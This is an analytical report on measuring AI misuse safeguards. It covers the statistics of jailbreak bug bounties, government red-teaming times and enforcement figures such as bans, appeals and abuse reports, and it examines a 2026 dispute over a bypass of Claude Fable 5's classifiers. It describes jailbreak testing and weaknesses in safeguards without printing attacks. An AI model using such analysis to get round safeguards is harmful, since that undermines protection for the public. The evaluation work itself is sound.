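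Sharma and colleagues tried to connect the two results by replaying a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against several set-ups. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against the ordinary model and 0.5% against the prototype. The improved classifiers with the prototype's broad scope, which refused 1.74% of traffic, let through even fewer of the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may not be fully representative, because participants wrote the prompts to beat the prototype and would have written different ones for another system.

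The public demonstration came closer to a human test of the 0.38% system because both covered chemical weapons. However, Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the version it put online, which one participant broke within a week.

In the 2026 paper, the final system's 0.05% refusal rate and 1,736 hours of human testing come from the same design guarding the same model. Together, they are better evidence about a usable safeguard than the longer bounty on the prototype.

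### What zero finds in 3,000 hours rules out

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate and that each find is independent of the others. The probability of finding none is then

P(no finds) = e^(−rate × hours)

When testers find nothing, the usual 95% upper limit is the rate of finds at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is 3 divided by the number of hours. For 3,000 hours, that is one find per 1,000 hours. With the researchers' mean estimate of 4,720 hours, it is one per 1,570. The final system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which rules out only rates above one per 580 hours.

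A popular service attracts many attackers, so even a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attempts can lead to several. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration together spent over 10,000 hours on attempts in a week. At that rate, they would have found about ten universal jailbreaks. A single find can be enough, because other people can copy a published jailbreak without searching for their own.

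The table gives the probability of finding nothing in 3,000 hours for systems of different strength.

| True average time per find | Probability of no finds in 3,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1,000 hours | 5% |
| 3,700 hours | 44% |
| 10,000 hours | 74% |
| 100,000 hours | 97% |

A result of zero is strong evidence against a very weak system, but it does little to distinguish a good system from an excellent one. A reader who initially thought 10,000 and 100,000 hours equally likely would raise the probability of 100,000 hours only from 50% to about 57%.

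The 3,700-hour row matches the public demonstration, where participants found one universal jailbreak in about that time. Participants in the earlier bounty would have had a 44% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in a system that robust. The two systems could therefore have been equally robust, even though one result looks like a success and the other like a failure.

Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a new version is better. If the final system of 2026 had been only as robust as the rebuilt older one, its testers would have expected 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries and found none about 32% of the time. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system and one in the final system, which is slightly more informative. If the rates were equal, a split at least that favourable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time.

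Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest high-risk find took 30 hours for the final system, longer than for any of the others. But the final system had only one find. The fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

### Why the rate is not constant

The calculation counts every hour of testing equally, which is unrealistic. If 183 people share 3,000 hours, they average about 16 hours each. The universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours. Most participants in the prototype bounty may have stopped too early, and a few experts working full time for the same total hours could have had a different result.

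The timing of the successes in the public demonstration also suggests that the success rate rose. All four people who passed every question did so in the last two of the seven days. If effort had been even and the rate constant, the chance of that would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. Participants had to learn how the system behaved before they could beat it. Anthropic also didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day, so people may have tried harder later in the week.

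Incentives affect how far participants develop their attacks as well as how many people take part. In the prototype bounty, an answer earned money once it had half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. For the last two systems in the 2026 tests, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top prize, added a bonus for more detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. They also replaced half the questions and gave participants sample questions with their checklists. These changes probably made the testing more efficient, but they make the four systems harder to compare.

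Some people who find a jailbreak may never report it. They can collect a bounty only by giving the jailbreak to the developer, who will then try to block it. Anyone who wants to keep using it, or can sell it for more than the bounty, has a reason to stay silent. Attackers also learn from one another, so a technique published next year could raise the rate for everyone at once.

Other differences make real attacks harder than the tests. In the public demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness those users exposed. The rate in a bounty could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among real attackers.

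### How the definition of success decides the result

Sharma and colleagues reported enough detail to show how the outcome of the prototype bounty changes with the criterion.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| One report answers all ten questions in at least half the unguarded model's detail | 0 of 113 reports |
| One report answers more than six questions in at least half the detail | 9 reports |
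| One report answers questions in full detail | at most 5 of 10 questions |
| One participant's reports, taken together, answer questions in similar detail to the unguarded model | at most 6 of 10 questions |

The nine reports come close to what Cunningham and colleagues later called high-risk vulnerabilities. By that standard, the bounty's count would have been up to nine instead of zero, or up to three per 1,000 hours.

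The nine reports may also exaggerate the danger. Sharma and colleagues thought that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied, because a long answer can earn points on a checklist without helping much in practice. They concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers.

The results also depend on the choice of questions. Only four reports succeeded on the most resistant question, compared with over 30 on the easiest. If the list had left out the hardest questions, the same attacks might have counted as universal.

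The researchers also had to decide which failures counted. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack had worked because of a fault in the software around the classifiers. They excluded it, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a safeguard claim covers the whole deployed system, including its faults. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement because such bugs can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

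Anthropic made a similar judgement about the public demonstration, in which four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. It considered only one of their methods universal and another borderline. The number of successes is therefore one, two or four, depending on how much an attacker is allowed to adapt the method between questions.

It is also unclear how much a partial success helps an attacker. Sharma and colleagues built a rough model in which making a weapon takes several steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, based on the best participant's six out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten of ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers present the model as an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that the steps are independent, but an attack that works on one question may well work on similar ones,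 and an attacker could look elsewhere for the missing steps.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties on biological misuse. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar challenge for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and raised the prize to $50,000.

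To win the main prize for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, a participant had to use a single prompt in a new chat and avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation. The moderation requirement means the contest tests more of the system than the model's answers alone. But the single-prompt rule excludes an attacker who uses a different prompt for each question, as a real one could, so outsiders would learn little about that kind of attack if nobody won.

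Outsiders do not know whether anybody won OpenAI's earlier rounds. OpenAI did not give the results when it announced the permanent programme, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers and findings. OpenAI has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but publishing the number of participants, hours and winners would do little to help an attacker. OpenAI may have doubled the prize because nobody had won, or because somebody had and it wanted more people to try. Without the hours and the number of jailbreaks found, outsiders cannot do even the simple calculation that Anthropic's results allow.

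OpenAI reports its other red-teaming mostly as conclusions. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that expert red-teamers got past the model's training on biological misuse, that the monitor caught the high-priority jailbreaks, and that the launched version blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified in these tests. It doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked or how many jailbreaks they found. A developer should be able to block attacks it has just patched, so the result for the launched version is mainly evidence that the patches worked. Anthropic's test of its retrained classifier, described earlier, was harder because it used attacks newer than those in the training data.

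OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This is a measure of effort, but there is no agreed way to convert GPU hours into hours of human work, and the card's opening summary does not give the number of jailbreaks found. The jailbreak scores later in the card come from attacks on the model without its production safeguards, so they measure only the effect of the model's training.

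### What government testers have published

The AI Security Institute's red-teamers work under very different conditions from bounty participants. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitor's reasoning and have individual safeguards switched off. An hour of this work is likely to expose more than an hour of bounty testing, so times from the two kinds of testing are not comparable.

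AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the broadest result, stating that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. This is strong evidence against any claim that a developer's safeguards cannot be broken, but it does not help rank developers, because every system tested failed.

The time that experts need is more useful for comparison. The British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute's Xander Davies probably gave the underlying figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). According to its summary, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42. Two timings are a small sample, but even if the time per find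 varied as widely as it does when finds occur at random at a constant rate, an increase that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

Davies also reported that, on a single model, his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to the developer's dedicated work on that narrow set. A harmful answer posted on some other subject therefore does not refute a claim about biological weapons safeguards.

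OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.5 system card that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and there is no result from the institute for the released one. OpenAI says the released version blocked the serious cybersecurity jailbreaks from its other red-teaming campaigns, but again gives no counts.

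The six-hour figure is also a single observation. If the experts found jailbreaks at a constant rate, the true average time to find one could be anywhere from under two hours to over 200. This uncertainty affects comparisons between GPT-5.5 and other models, but the result still shows that GPT-5.5's safeguards could be broken.

Other government results are not public in a usable form. Cunningham and colleagues thank the institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their classifiers, but do not report what each found.

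### What an outsider can infer

A successful attack can refute a robustness claim about the same version and the same kind of misuse, depending on how the claim is worded. One universal jailbreak disproves a claim that none exists, but not Anthropic's more modest expectation, which allows for effective public jailbreaks on some days. It does not settle OpenAI's claim that users cannot cause severe harm either, because OpenAI also relies on noticing attackers and closing their accounts.

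When testers fail to find a jailbreak, the result supports a claim only about the version they tested and the effort they spent. Anthropic's prototype bounty is reasonable evidence that a typical participant would not have found a universal jailbreak for that prototype in a few days. It is much weaker evidence about what an expert could do in several months, or about a later version with different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues recommend repeating human red-teaming regularly, partly because developers who rely on automated tests can end up with safeguards that work well only on those tests.

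Even a perfectly run bounty would measure only what people can do when a developer asks them to attack its safeguards. Outsiders could not learn from the results how many real users are trying to misuse a service, or how many of those users the developer notices.

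## What do counts of banned accounts and other enforcement actions reveal?

Enforcement counts record the actions a developer took against real users, which a bounty cannot measure. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. OpenAI publishes its reports of child sexual abuse, its referrals to the police and descriptions of selected cases. None of these totals gives the number of people who sought help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

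### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page, which it updates every six months. The series goes back to the second half of 2024, which Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) covered.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Child-safety reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
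| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

Anthropic does not break down the bans by reason or give the number of users or requests alongside them. According to its help pages, it can ban accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, or sign-up from an unsupported location. The count therefore does not distinguish a ban for signing up from a country where Claude is unavailable from a ban for asking how to make a nerve agent.

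A total this large can easily hide grave misuse. Suppose 100 of the 11.4 million bans were for seeking help with biological weapons. If that number rose to 10,000, the published total would probably still round to 11.4 million.

Anthropic counts only child-safety violations separately from other misuse. It reports these cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 reports came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 from other cases such as grooming. The sum is 254 less than the total Anthropic states, and Anthropic does not explain the gap.

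OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the same half-year, compared with 75,027 in the first half of 2025, but gives no total for banned accounts. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or image, and that follow-up reports also count, so the number of offenders could be much smaller. OpenAI reports requests for abusive material as well as uploads. The company differs from Anthropic in its products, its number of users and possibly what it reports, so its total, about eight times Anthropic's, does not show that ChatGPT's users are more abusive.

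OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company announced the figure alongside new limits on conversations about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of banned accounts. OpenAI plans to publish a fuller report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months.

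### Four explanations for twice as many bans

If a company bans only people who break its rules, the number of bans is

bans = users × share of users who break the rules × share of rule-breakers caught

Suppose a service has a million users, 1% of them abusive, and catches 40% of the abusers. It bans 4,000 accounts and misses 6,000. The next year it bans 8,000. The table shows four ways the number of bans could double.

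| What changed | Users | Abusive accounts | Detection rate | Bans | Abusive accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Abuse doubled | 1 million | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Detection doubled | 1 million | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| User base doubled | 2 million | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Rules changed | 1 million | 10,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 6,000 |

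In the last row, the company catches no more abusers than before but also bans 4,000 people for living in an unsupported country. The number of bans is the same in all four cases, while the number of abusers not caught ranges from 2,000 to 12,000.

A developer could rule out some of these explanations by publishing more data. The number of active users would show whether the user base had doubled, and a breakdown of the count by reason would show the effect of the new rule. But readers would still need a separate measurement of the detection rate to distinguish more abuse from better detection.

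The rise in OpenAI's police referrals probably reflects a change in its rules. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the earlier number at about 15 to 30 a year. If both figures count the same kind of case, the rate rose at least 27-fold, and neither violent intent nor the number of users is likely to have grown that much. According to the same article, OpenAI's leaders had decided against referring one user whom employees considered dangerous. That user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI has since said that it would refer such an account today. Its staff had already noticed this user, so a low number of referrals did not mean that detection had failed.

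The changes in Anthropic's figures are harder to explain. In August 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) described the bans as enforcing its usage policy. By January 2026, the description also included its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, and the number of bans had doubled. Anthropic may have begun counting more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully. Bans then rose nearly eightfold while the description stayed the same, so the new wording cannot explain the later rise, and Anthropic gives no reason for it.

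Detection methods also changed. Anthropic's child-safety figure rose from 613 to 5,005 in the half-year when the company first mentioned using classifiers as well as fingerprint matching. The WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* similarly cautions that NCMEC statistics in general can rise because a platform has changed its automated moderation or its criteria for reporting.

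These figures all count accounts or reports, not people. A total of 500 banned accounts could come from one spammer who opened them with a script or from 500 separate spammers.

### Appeals as a measure of wrongful bans

When a company overturns a ban on appeal, it is usually admitting a mistake, so the share of appeals that succeed is a partial measure of wrongful bans. Anthropic's overturned bans equaled 3.3% of appeals in the second half of 2025 and 10.6% in the first half of 2026, while appeals stayed at roughly 3.5% of bans. If users were as willing to appeal as before and reviewers applied the same standards, the share of wrongful bans roughly tripled. This is the most informative change in the series, although reviewers may have become more lenient.

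The number of wrongful bans depends on two quantities that Anthropic does not publish:

wrongful bans = bans overturned ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

If half of all wrongly banned users appealed and won, 42,000 successful appeals would imply 84,000 wrongful bans. If only one in twenty did, the number would be 840,000, or about 7% of all bans.

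The 10.6% success rate for appeals could overstate or understate the share of bans that were wrongful. Abusers have little reason to appeal when they can open another account, so people with a good case are probably overrepresented among those who do, which would make the rate too high. On the other hand, reviewers may reject justified appeals, and many innocent users may switch to another chatbot without appealing. Timing also makes the comparison less exact, because an appeal filed in January may concern a ban from December.

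Anthropic could avoid most of these biases by rechecking a random sample of its bans. If 5% of bans were wrongful, a sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about 1.4 percentage points. But even a perfect measure of wrongful bans would leave out missed misuse, because users the company never noticed were never banned. A company that banned only the most blatant offenders would probably have very few bans overturned.

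### How social platforms estimate prevalence

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for much longer. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, with figures nobody outside could verify. A count of removed posts has the same four explanations as a count of bans. Facebook and YouTube therefore also publish estimates of prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks the rules. The platform draws a random sample of views, reviewers judge the content of each, and

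prevalence = views of violating content in the sample ÷ all views in the sample

Platforms sample views because a harmful post does more harm when more people see it. The sample also includes content that the automated filters missed, so prevalence measures what users still see after moderation. If removals double while prevalence stays flat, users see as much abuse as before.

Sampling works well when abuse is common. If 0.1% of views break a rule, a sample of 100,000 views will contain about 100 that do. Chance would typically move that number by about 10, so the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. The platform would easily notice if abuse doubled.

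The same sample is nearly useless for measuring very rare misuse. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million requests, 100 of them harmful, about 90% of random samples of 100,000 would contain no harmful requests. After finding none, the company could say with 95% confidence only that its traffic contained fewer than about 3,000, which is 30 times the true number. To find about 100, reviewers would have to read every request, which at a minute each would keep more than 800 people busy for a year.

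Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge one harmless request in 10,000 to be harmful, they will report about ten harmful requests in the sample of 100,000, when the expected number of truly harmful ones is 0.1. The estimate would then mostly reflect the reviewers' error rate.

A company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where it expects misuse. Suppose a classifier ranks all 100 million requests by risk and reviewers read the top 100,000. If 60 of the 100 harmful requests are in that group, reviewers can find them, far more than a random sample would catch. The developer most needs to know about the other 40, which are scattered among the 99.9 million requests the classifier ranked as less risky. Planted test requests avoid this difficulty because the tester knows how many there are.

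A chatbot company's estimate is also harder for outsiders to check than a social network's. Researchers can collect public posts and judge them independently, but most chatbot conversations are private.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. Article 15, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires all providers except most small firms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template with a section for these indicators.

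Accuracy, in the statistical sense, is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it can be very misleading when misuse is rare. In the example of 100 harmful requests among 100 million, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9999% accurate. An error rate based on appeals can also mislead. Dividing successful appeals by bans in Anthropic's latest figures gives 0.37%, which a company could report as its error rate even if it had wrongly banned hundreds of thousands of people who never appealed.

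In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate or effective, and that the required reports omit precision and recall (the detection rate). He thinks basic transparency reports are unlikely to include these measures, but closer scrutiny of the largest platforms might produce them.

Both AI companies already report under the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and several other services in the EU, and explains that the company breaks its moderation actions down by type of violation, means of detection and restriction applied. This breakdown is more detailed than a single total of bans, but OpenAI's counting rules make the data easy to misread. OpenAI counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions. It also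 records warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions may be well above the number of people who lost access.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. Anthropic says the reporting template does not always suit a service like Claude. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini chatbot.

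On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with additional rules, including a requirement to assess risks to public security. Services in this class must report twice a year and undergo independent audits. Zornetta considers these audits one of the Act's most important answers to unverifiable disclosures.

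It is unclear how far this will reach into misuse of the chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, approved researchers could request data to study whether OpenAI's measures against misuse are adequate. Serious incidents involving the most advanced models are covered separately by the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

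### What case reports add

Developers also publish accounts of specific operations they have shut down. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That is far fewer than Anthropic's millions of bans, but readers learn more about misuse from each case than from thousands of unexplained bans. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks. A social network's security team could use such details to look for the same behaviour on its own service.

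These reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some real offenders, and statistics could not easily replace them, because a ban total alone doesn't show whether a company banned anyone more dangerous than a spammer. The cases also show the limits of a ban. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after earlier enforcement and seemed to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so closing their ChatGPT accounts may only move part of that work elsewhere.

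General conclusions drawn from the cases call for more caution. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that malicious users were mostly using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. That may be right, but it describes only the people OpenAI caught. Anyone skilled enough to gain a new ability might also be better at avoiding detection.

One case suggests how a developer could estimate the share of misuse it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. If OpenAI recorded whether it had already noticed each operation that outsiders brought to it, it could roughly estimate its detection rate. Having already noticed 15 out of 20, for example, would suggest a rate of 75%. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of operations that outsiders also notice. Scammers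 have to contact their victims, often on other companies' platforms, while someone working alone on a pathogen may leave no trace outside the chatbot.

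## What did the dispute over Claude Fable 5 show about these figures?

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its misuse safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, no AI company had faced such an order before. Anthropic published figures about the safeguards at launch and more when the model returned. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed in a way that mattered, and none of the figures could settle the question.

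### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When the classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

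Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the British AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. By the same calculation as for the earlier bounties, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out only discovery rates above about one per 330 hours.

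On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reported that Amazon had first taken its findings to Anthropic and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also discussed the issue with officials. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

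### How serious the bypass was

On 12 June, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the software vulnerabilities it had exposed were minor and already known, in a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

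According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Officials made much of their case in anonymous remarks to reporters, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* relayed several of these remarks from Axios. Officials complained that Anthropic had released the model before a new government clearinghouse could review it, and that the company had known a jailbreak might occur. These complaints are mostly about Anthropic's conduct and give little information about how much harm the bypass could do.

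The Center for AI Safety gave a better reason to take the bypass seriously. Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way around them would bring that danger back.

Whether this argument applies depends on what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique would have produced on difficult vulnerabilities that only a model of this class can find. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed an ability to find such vulnerabilities, but a trial on simple, known flaws was very unlikely to expose one. A trial on hard targets would have been more informative, and Anthropic did not report one when it restored access.

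Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped establish bug bounties, says she is the only outside expert to have read the report. She concluded that no jailbreak had occurred, according to Techzine. She also joined more than 100 security specialists and executives in signing an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Her conclusion deserves more weight than most because she read the evidence, but other outsiders cannot check it.

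Anthropic's bounty result is compatible with both positions. A narrow bypass does not contradict the claim that nobody has found a universal one, and officials could still worry about a narrow bypass if it gave access to something dangerous.

### Why "5% of sessions" is hard to interpret

A session can contain one request or hundreds, and Anthropic did not define the term in its announcement. If a classifier flags each request with the same small probability p, independently of the others, then for sessions of n requests

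share of sessions with a fallback = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a classifier that flags one request in 1,000.

| Type of session | Requests | Sessions with at least one fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 5 | 0.5% |
| Long conversation | 50 | 4.9% |
| Long automated job | 500 | 39% |

The classifier is the same in every row. If 90% of sessions were short chats and 10% were long automated jobs, 4.4% of all sessions would include a fallback. If the share of automated jobs rose to 20%, the figure would be 8.3%.

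An average over sessions also gives little weight to the heaviest users. In the example with 10% automated jobs, the 4.4% of sessions with a fallback contain about 36% of all requests. This matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic advertised it as strongest on long, complex tasks.

Real flags are not independent. A student revising for a biology exam may trigger the filter repeatedly, while most people never do. Session rates therefore still rise with length, but probably less steeply than in the table.

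The session rate is not directly comparable to the refusal rate Anthropic had reported for its newer weapons classifiers, which was 0.05% of single queries. At that rate, 4.9% of sessions with 100 queries would include a refusal, so the difference in units alone could produce the hundredfold gap. The units are probably not the whole explanation, because Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects and Anthropic deliberately made them more cautious.

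Anthropic described the figure as "early data" and published it on the day of the launch, so it cannot reflect use by the general public and presumably came from staff or customers with early access. The public used the launch version for three days before the suspension. Anthropic changed the classifiers before access resumed, but did not give a new session rate when it announced the change.

### "Over 99%" of one technique

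Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique. The 99% is therefore a detection rate for an attack Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop. Anthropic did not say how many attempts there were or how much they varied, so readers cannot tell how well the classifier would handle a reworded version of the attack.

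A 1% failure rate also means less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and its monitoring might notice dozens of failed attempts.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. Even a small increase could matter to a programmer who sends 200 requests a day. If the chance of a flag rose from 0.1% to 0.2% per request, the share of days with at least one fallback would rise from 18% to 33%.

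Anthropic's own account of the bypass makes the 99% weaker evidence of safety. If the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, blocking it prevented little harm. The figure mainly shows that Anthropic had dealt with the behaviour the government objected to.

### The American testing centre's verdict

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of Fable 5, so outsiders know its verdict only through Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety wrote that, earlier in June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop making its evaluations of AI models public.

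The government did confirm a review. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He gave no finding about how strong the safeguards were.

Even if Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, it is of little use for judging the fix. CAISI apparently gave the same praise to the safeguards that prompted the suspension and to the ones that ended it, so readers can't tell from it whether the new classifier made a difference. "Extraordinarily strong" also has no scale. The British institute reported that its experts needed six hours to break an earlier version of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which is less flattering but more informative because readers can compare it with other times.

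### The classifier safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Because the classifiers block requests that merely resemble an attack, they are still likely to block a real attack that they slightly misjudge. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

A large margin is a reasonable precaution while a filter is new, but it makes false refusals harder to define. After the model returned, Anthropic published a post that sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. The last column of the table uses invented numbers to divide 1,000 blocked requests among these categories.

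| Category | Examples | Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 | Blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, malware | block | 20 |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, developing exploits | block until it can verify users better | 180 |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin | 500 |
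| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | allow, though the margin may catch some | 300 |

The number of false refusals by the same filter on the same day depends on which blocked requests are counted. It is 300 if only benign requests count, and 800 if low-risk dual-use requests count too. A penetration tester hired to break into a client's network would also consider her blocked request harmless, so the total could approach 980.

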